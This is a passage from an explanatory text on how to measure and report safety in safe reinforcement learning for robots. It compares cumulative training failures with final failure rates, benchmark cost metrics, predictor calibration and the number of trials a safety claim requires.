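Method A also needed 2,000 human labels, while method B needed none. The finished robots deliver 95% of their parcels with A and 93% with B. A looks six times safer than B in the main run, but it caused 200 more falls than B over the whole project.

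The ranking changes again with the reader's situation. If A's staged falls and pretraining took place in a simulator, A had 170 real falls and B had 420. A company that copies the finished recipe skips the tuning and needs only one main run, so it can expect 460 falls with A and 60 with B. If it can also reuse A's trained predictor, it can expect 10 falls with A. Readers can't work out all of these figures from a published total alone, so they need the separate rows.

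Tuning can cause more violations than any other stage of training, and it is easy to leave out of the count. Ascari and colleagues tried 16 settings of their Lagrangian baseline on each of their two simulated maps, with three seeds per setting, and published the average violations for each setting. These runs total about 26,200 violations on the large map and 4,200 on the small one. At the rates of the chosen settings, the ten seeds of the main experiment would add about 7,700 and 770. The near-zero figure for their own pretrained critic also covers only the main run.

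The same sweep shows why task performance should be reported in its own column. On the large map, the setting with the fewest violations, about 206 per run, had a return of zero. Ascari and colleagues therefore chose the setting with the fewest violations among those that solved the task, which had about 773 per run.

### Final, average and cumulative figures

The robot described at the start trained for 2,000 episodes of 20 steps and fell 300 times, always in the first 500 episodes. Three common measures give three different impressions of this run:

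- The final policy had no falls in 1,000 test crossings.
- The average cost was 0.15 falls per episode, which meets a budget of 0.2.
- The cumulative count was 300 falls.

A buyer of the finished robot mainly needs the first figure. The second shows whether training kept to an agreed average, and the third shows how many repairs the owner had to pay for. *COP-Q* (2026) reports how often the final policies of several walking robots fell in 1,000 test episodes, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't measure how often the robots fell during training.

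OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated navigation tasks, was an attempt to standardise such comparisons. In the accompanying paper, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommended reporting the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the *cost rate* over all of training:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{sum of all costs during training}}{\text{total number of steps}}$$

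The robot's cost rate is $300/40{,}000 = 0.0075$ per step. Multiplying it by the average episode length of 20 steps gives an average cost of 0.15 per episode, which the designers can compare with their budget.

Ray and colleagues wanted the cost rate to include everything the agent did in training, since separate test episodes can miss harm. They also counted costs within the budget, because equal total costs usually mean equal risk. They acknowledged that a long run can "average away" early harm. If the robot drives another 360,000 steps without falling, its cost rate drops to 0.00075, but the 300 falls still happened. They also acknowledged that the cost rate hides instability, since a robot that alternates between 0 and 0.3 falls per episode has the same rate as one that stays at 0.15.

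A newer benchmark measures the excess over the budget instead. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained agents on eight simulated tasks for 500 million steps per run, with a cost limit $d$ of 25 per episode. Their measure of cumulative violation is

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\left(\hat{C}(t) - d,\ 0\right) dt$$

where $\hat{C}(t)$ is the policy's evaluated cost per episode after $t$ steps, and training lasts from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by half the budget on average. Despite its name, the measure is an average over training, and costs below the limit don't count.

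Two runs with almost the same total harm can therefore score very differently. Suppose one agent has a cost of 75 per episode for the first tenth of training and 20 after that, while another has a cost of 25 throughout. Their average costs are 25.5 and 25, but the first agent's cumulative violation is $0.1 \times 50/25 = 0.2$ and the second's is 0. The measure is good for finding periods when an agent broke its limit, but it can't replace a count of failures. It may also miss some of the harm from random exploration, because it uses evaluated costs.

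Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods in this way on the easiest level of each task. All four change how the policy learns without altering individual actions. They also measured reward efficiency, the area under the reward curve relative to the best final reward, which is high for methods that learn early. P3O, which raises its penalty when the agent breaks the limit, had the highest average efficiency, at 0.59. Two Lagrangian methods had 0.51 and 0.48. P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle, counting two tasks where all the methods tied because none exceeded the limit.

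A final score doesn't show whether a method stayed within its cost limit throughout training. On Humanoid Velocity, where a simulated humanoid has to run without exceeding a speed limit, all four methods met the cost limit at the end. Three of them had broken it during training, and P3O's average excess was larger than that limit itself. The fourth method, FOCOPS, never broke the cost limit, but it barely learned the task.

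A record without violations can also mean the test was too easy. On the two tied tasks, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, even an ordinary agent that ignored costs finished within the limit. Testers should therefore always include an agent without protection, because if that agent also stays safe, the test can't show whether the protection works.

### Testing the predictor itself

A low failure count doesn't show that the predictor works, because the task may be easy or the policy may have learned to avoid unsafe actions. Testing the predictor directly requires a set of actions with known outcomes, including actions the filter would block. For blocked actions, testers can get the outcomes from a simulator or a person's judgement.

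Suppose 1% of 10,000 proposed actions are unsafe. The predictor detects 95% of unsafe actions and gives a false alarm for 5% of safe ones:

| | Predictor warns | Predictor allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 95 of the 590 warnings, about 16%, are correct. The predictor is 95% accurate, but a useless predictor that allowed every action would be 99% accurate. Testers should therefore report missed dangers and false alarms separately. If the policy improves until only 0.1% of its proposals are unsafe, fewer than 2% of the same predictor's warnings are correct. A rise during training in the share of warnings that are false therefore doesn't prove that the predictor is getting worse.

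*Calibration* is a separate property. A predictor is calibrated if its estimates match what happens, so that about a fifth of the actions it rates at 0.2 end in failure. The estimates of a safety critic with a discount should instead match the average of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps until failure and $\gamma^T$ counts as zero if no failure follows. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, and 40 of 100 actions rated near 0.2 lead to a fall seven steps later. The average is $0.4 \times 0.9^7$, or about 0.19, so the critic is well calibrated even though 40% of the actions ended in a fall.

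Estimates of low risk are hard to check. If 100 actions are each rated at a 1% risk of failure, testers should expect one failure. If the true risk were 3%, they would still see one failure or none about a fifth of the time. They can check an estimate of 50% with a few dozen actions, but distinguishing 1% from 3% takes many hundreds.

The test actions also have to resemble those the current policy proposes. Suppose the predictor detects 99% of dangerous actions at low speed and 60% at high speed. In the old records, 90% of the dangerous actions were slow, so the overall detection rate is $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.6$, about 95%. The current policy drives faster, and 80% of its dangerous proposals come at high speed, so the overall rate falls to $0.2 \times 0.99 + 0.8 \times 0.6$, about 68%. To measure the rate for the current policy, testers can freeze the policy, record its proposals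 before the filter changes them, and judge which actions in a random sample are dangerous.

Testers can also deliberately change the conditions. Ju and colleagues trained their fall predictor only on flat ground, then tested it on randomly generated uneven ground with stronger pushes. The predictor's combined safety estimate dropped before failures, and its networks disagreed more in unfamiliar conditions. Such disagreement can be a sign that the estimates are less reliable, but testers still need to count missed dangers and false alarms separately for each condition.

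### How many safe trials a claim needs

Suppose a team claims that its finished robot falls in less than 1% of episodes. If the true rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no falls in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. To support the claim at 95% confidence, the team needs enough episodes that a robot with a rate of $p$ or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

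The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small.

| Claimed limit per episode | Episodes needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a robot never falls in 1,000 test episodes, the number in *COP-Q*, the test can therefore support an upper limit of about 0.3% on its fall rate. Nakamura and colleagues' robot arm never spilled its sweets in 60 trials with the switching filter, which supports an upper limit of just under 5% on its spill rate.

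The team has to fix the number of episodes in advance. If it plans to accept one fall, it needs 473 episodes for a limit of 1%. If it instead repeats the 299-episode test until a batch contains no falls, a robot with a true fall rate of 1% will eventually pass, after about 20 batches on average.

The calculation applies only to a frozen policy under unchanged conditions. Three hundred training episodes without a fall don't support a 1% limit on the latest policy's fall rate, because earlier policies controlled the agent in most of them. Likewise, 299 crossings of a dry platform don't support any claim about a wet one.

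It also matters whether a rate refers to steps or episodes. A failure rate of 0.0001 per step sounds tiny, but over an episode of 500 steps the chance of a failure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{500} \approx 4.9\%$$

To keep the risk below 1% per episode, the rate per step has to be below about 0.00002. The formula assumes the same risk at every step. If the danger is concentrated in a few difficult episodes, the risk is lower than 1% in most episodes and much higher in the difficult ones.

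The predictor in the table above missed 5 unsafe actions among 10,000 actions. Suppose every unsafe action causes a fall unless the filter replaces it, and the replacements are always harmless. The robot then has a 0.0005 chance of falling at each step, or about a 22% chance of falling over 500 steps. Without a filter it would almost certainly fall, so a detection rate of 95% is a large improvement, but the robot is still far from safe over long episodes.

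Brorholt and colleagues knew the true probabilities in their simulated test environments, so they calculated each final policy's chance of an unsafe episode exactly instead of estimating it from samples. They counted violations during training separately. The exact calculation was possible because the environments were small, with between 202 and 2,000 states, and the researchers had a complete model of them, which they wouldn't have for a physical robot.

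### Ratios, seeds and simulated worlds

A ratio of successes to failures can hide the number of failures, which matters most to an owner. A robot with 10 successes and 1 failure has the same ratio as one with 1,000 successes and 100 failures, but the second robot failed 99 more times. Recovery RL's success-to-violation ratio adds 1 to both counts, so a robot that never moves scores 1, while one that makes 100 deliveries and falls 200 times scores about 0.5.

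Averages over many tasks have a similar problem. SPICE's average advantage over a neural critic came mostly from two of ten benchmarks. In *CRAX*, one of the Lagrangian methods met the cost limit in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but it earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two. P3O earned the highest reward of any safe method in eight, but it met the limit in only 71%. Which method is better depends on how much someone values staying within the limit, and a combined score would hide that choice.

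Random variation makes such comparisons less certain. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds and calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval would be with fewer. It extended on either side of the average final score by about 90% of that average with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to score similarly. A narrow published interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a method is consistent.

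The number of failures in each run is often more useful than the average. If five robots fall 0, 0, 0, 0 and 50 times during training, the average is 10, even though four robots never fall and the fifth falls enough times to wreck it.

Unequal tuning can reverse a ranking of methods even with many seeds. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered one general training setting from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of three methods on a block-pushing task rose from 25–34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS. A team that tunes its own method thoroughly and runs the others with default settings could produce a difference this large even if its method is no better. Equal tuning makes the comparison fairer, but each extra run adds to the total number of failures.

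Counts of unsafe interactions on physical machines still seem to be rare and small. The small hardware tests of Nakamura and colleagues and *SafeLoop* covered only finished systems. Vignola and colleagues measured harm while their race car was learning, but as lost energy rather than a collision count. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a method meant to make training on physical robots safer, but all its experiments ran in simulation, with hardware work still to come. The method also relies on a safe region designed by hand and a recovery controller that can fail. On a real robot, the count would have to include any failures that engineers caused while building and testing these two parts.
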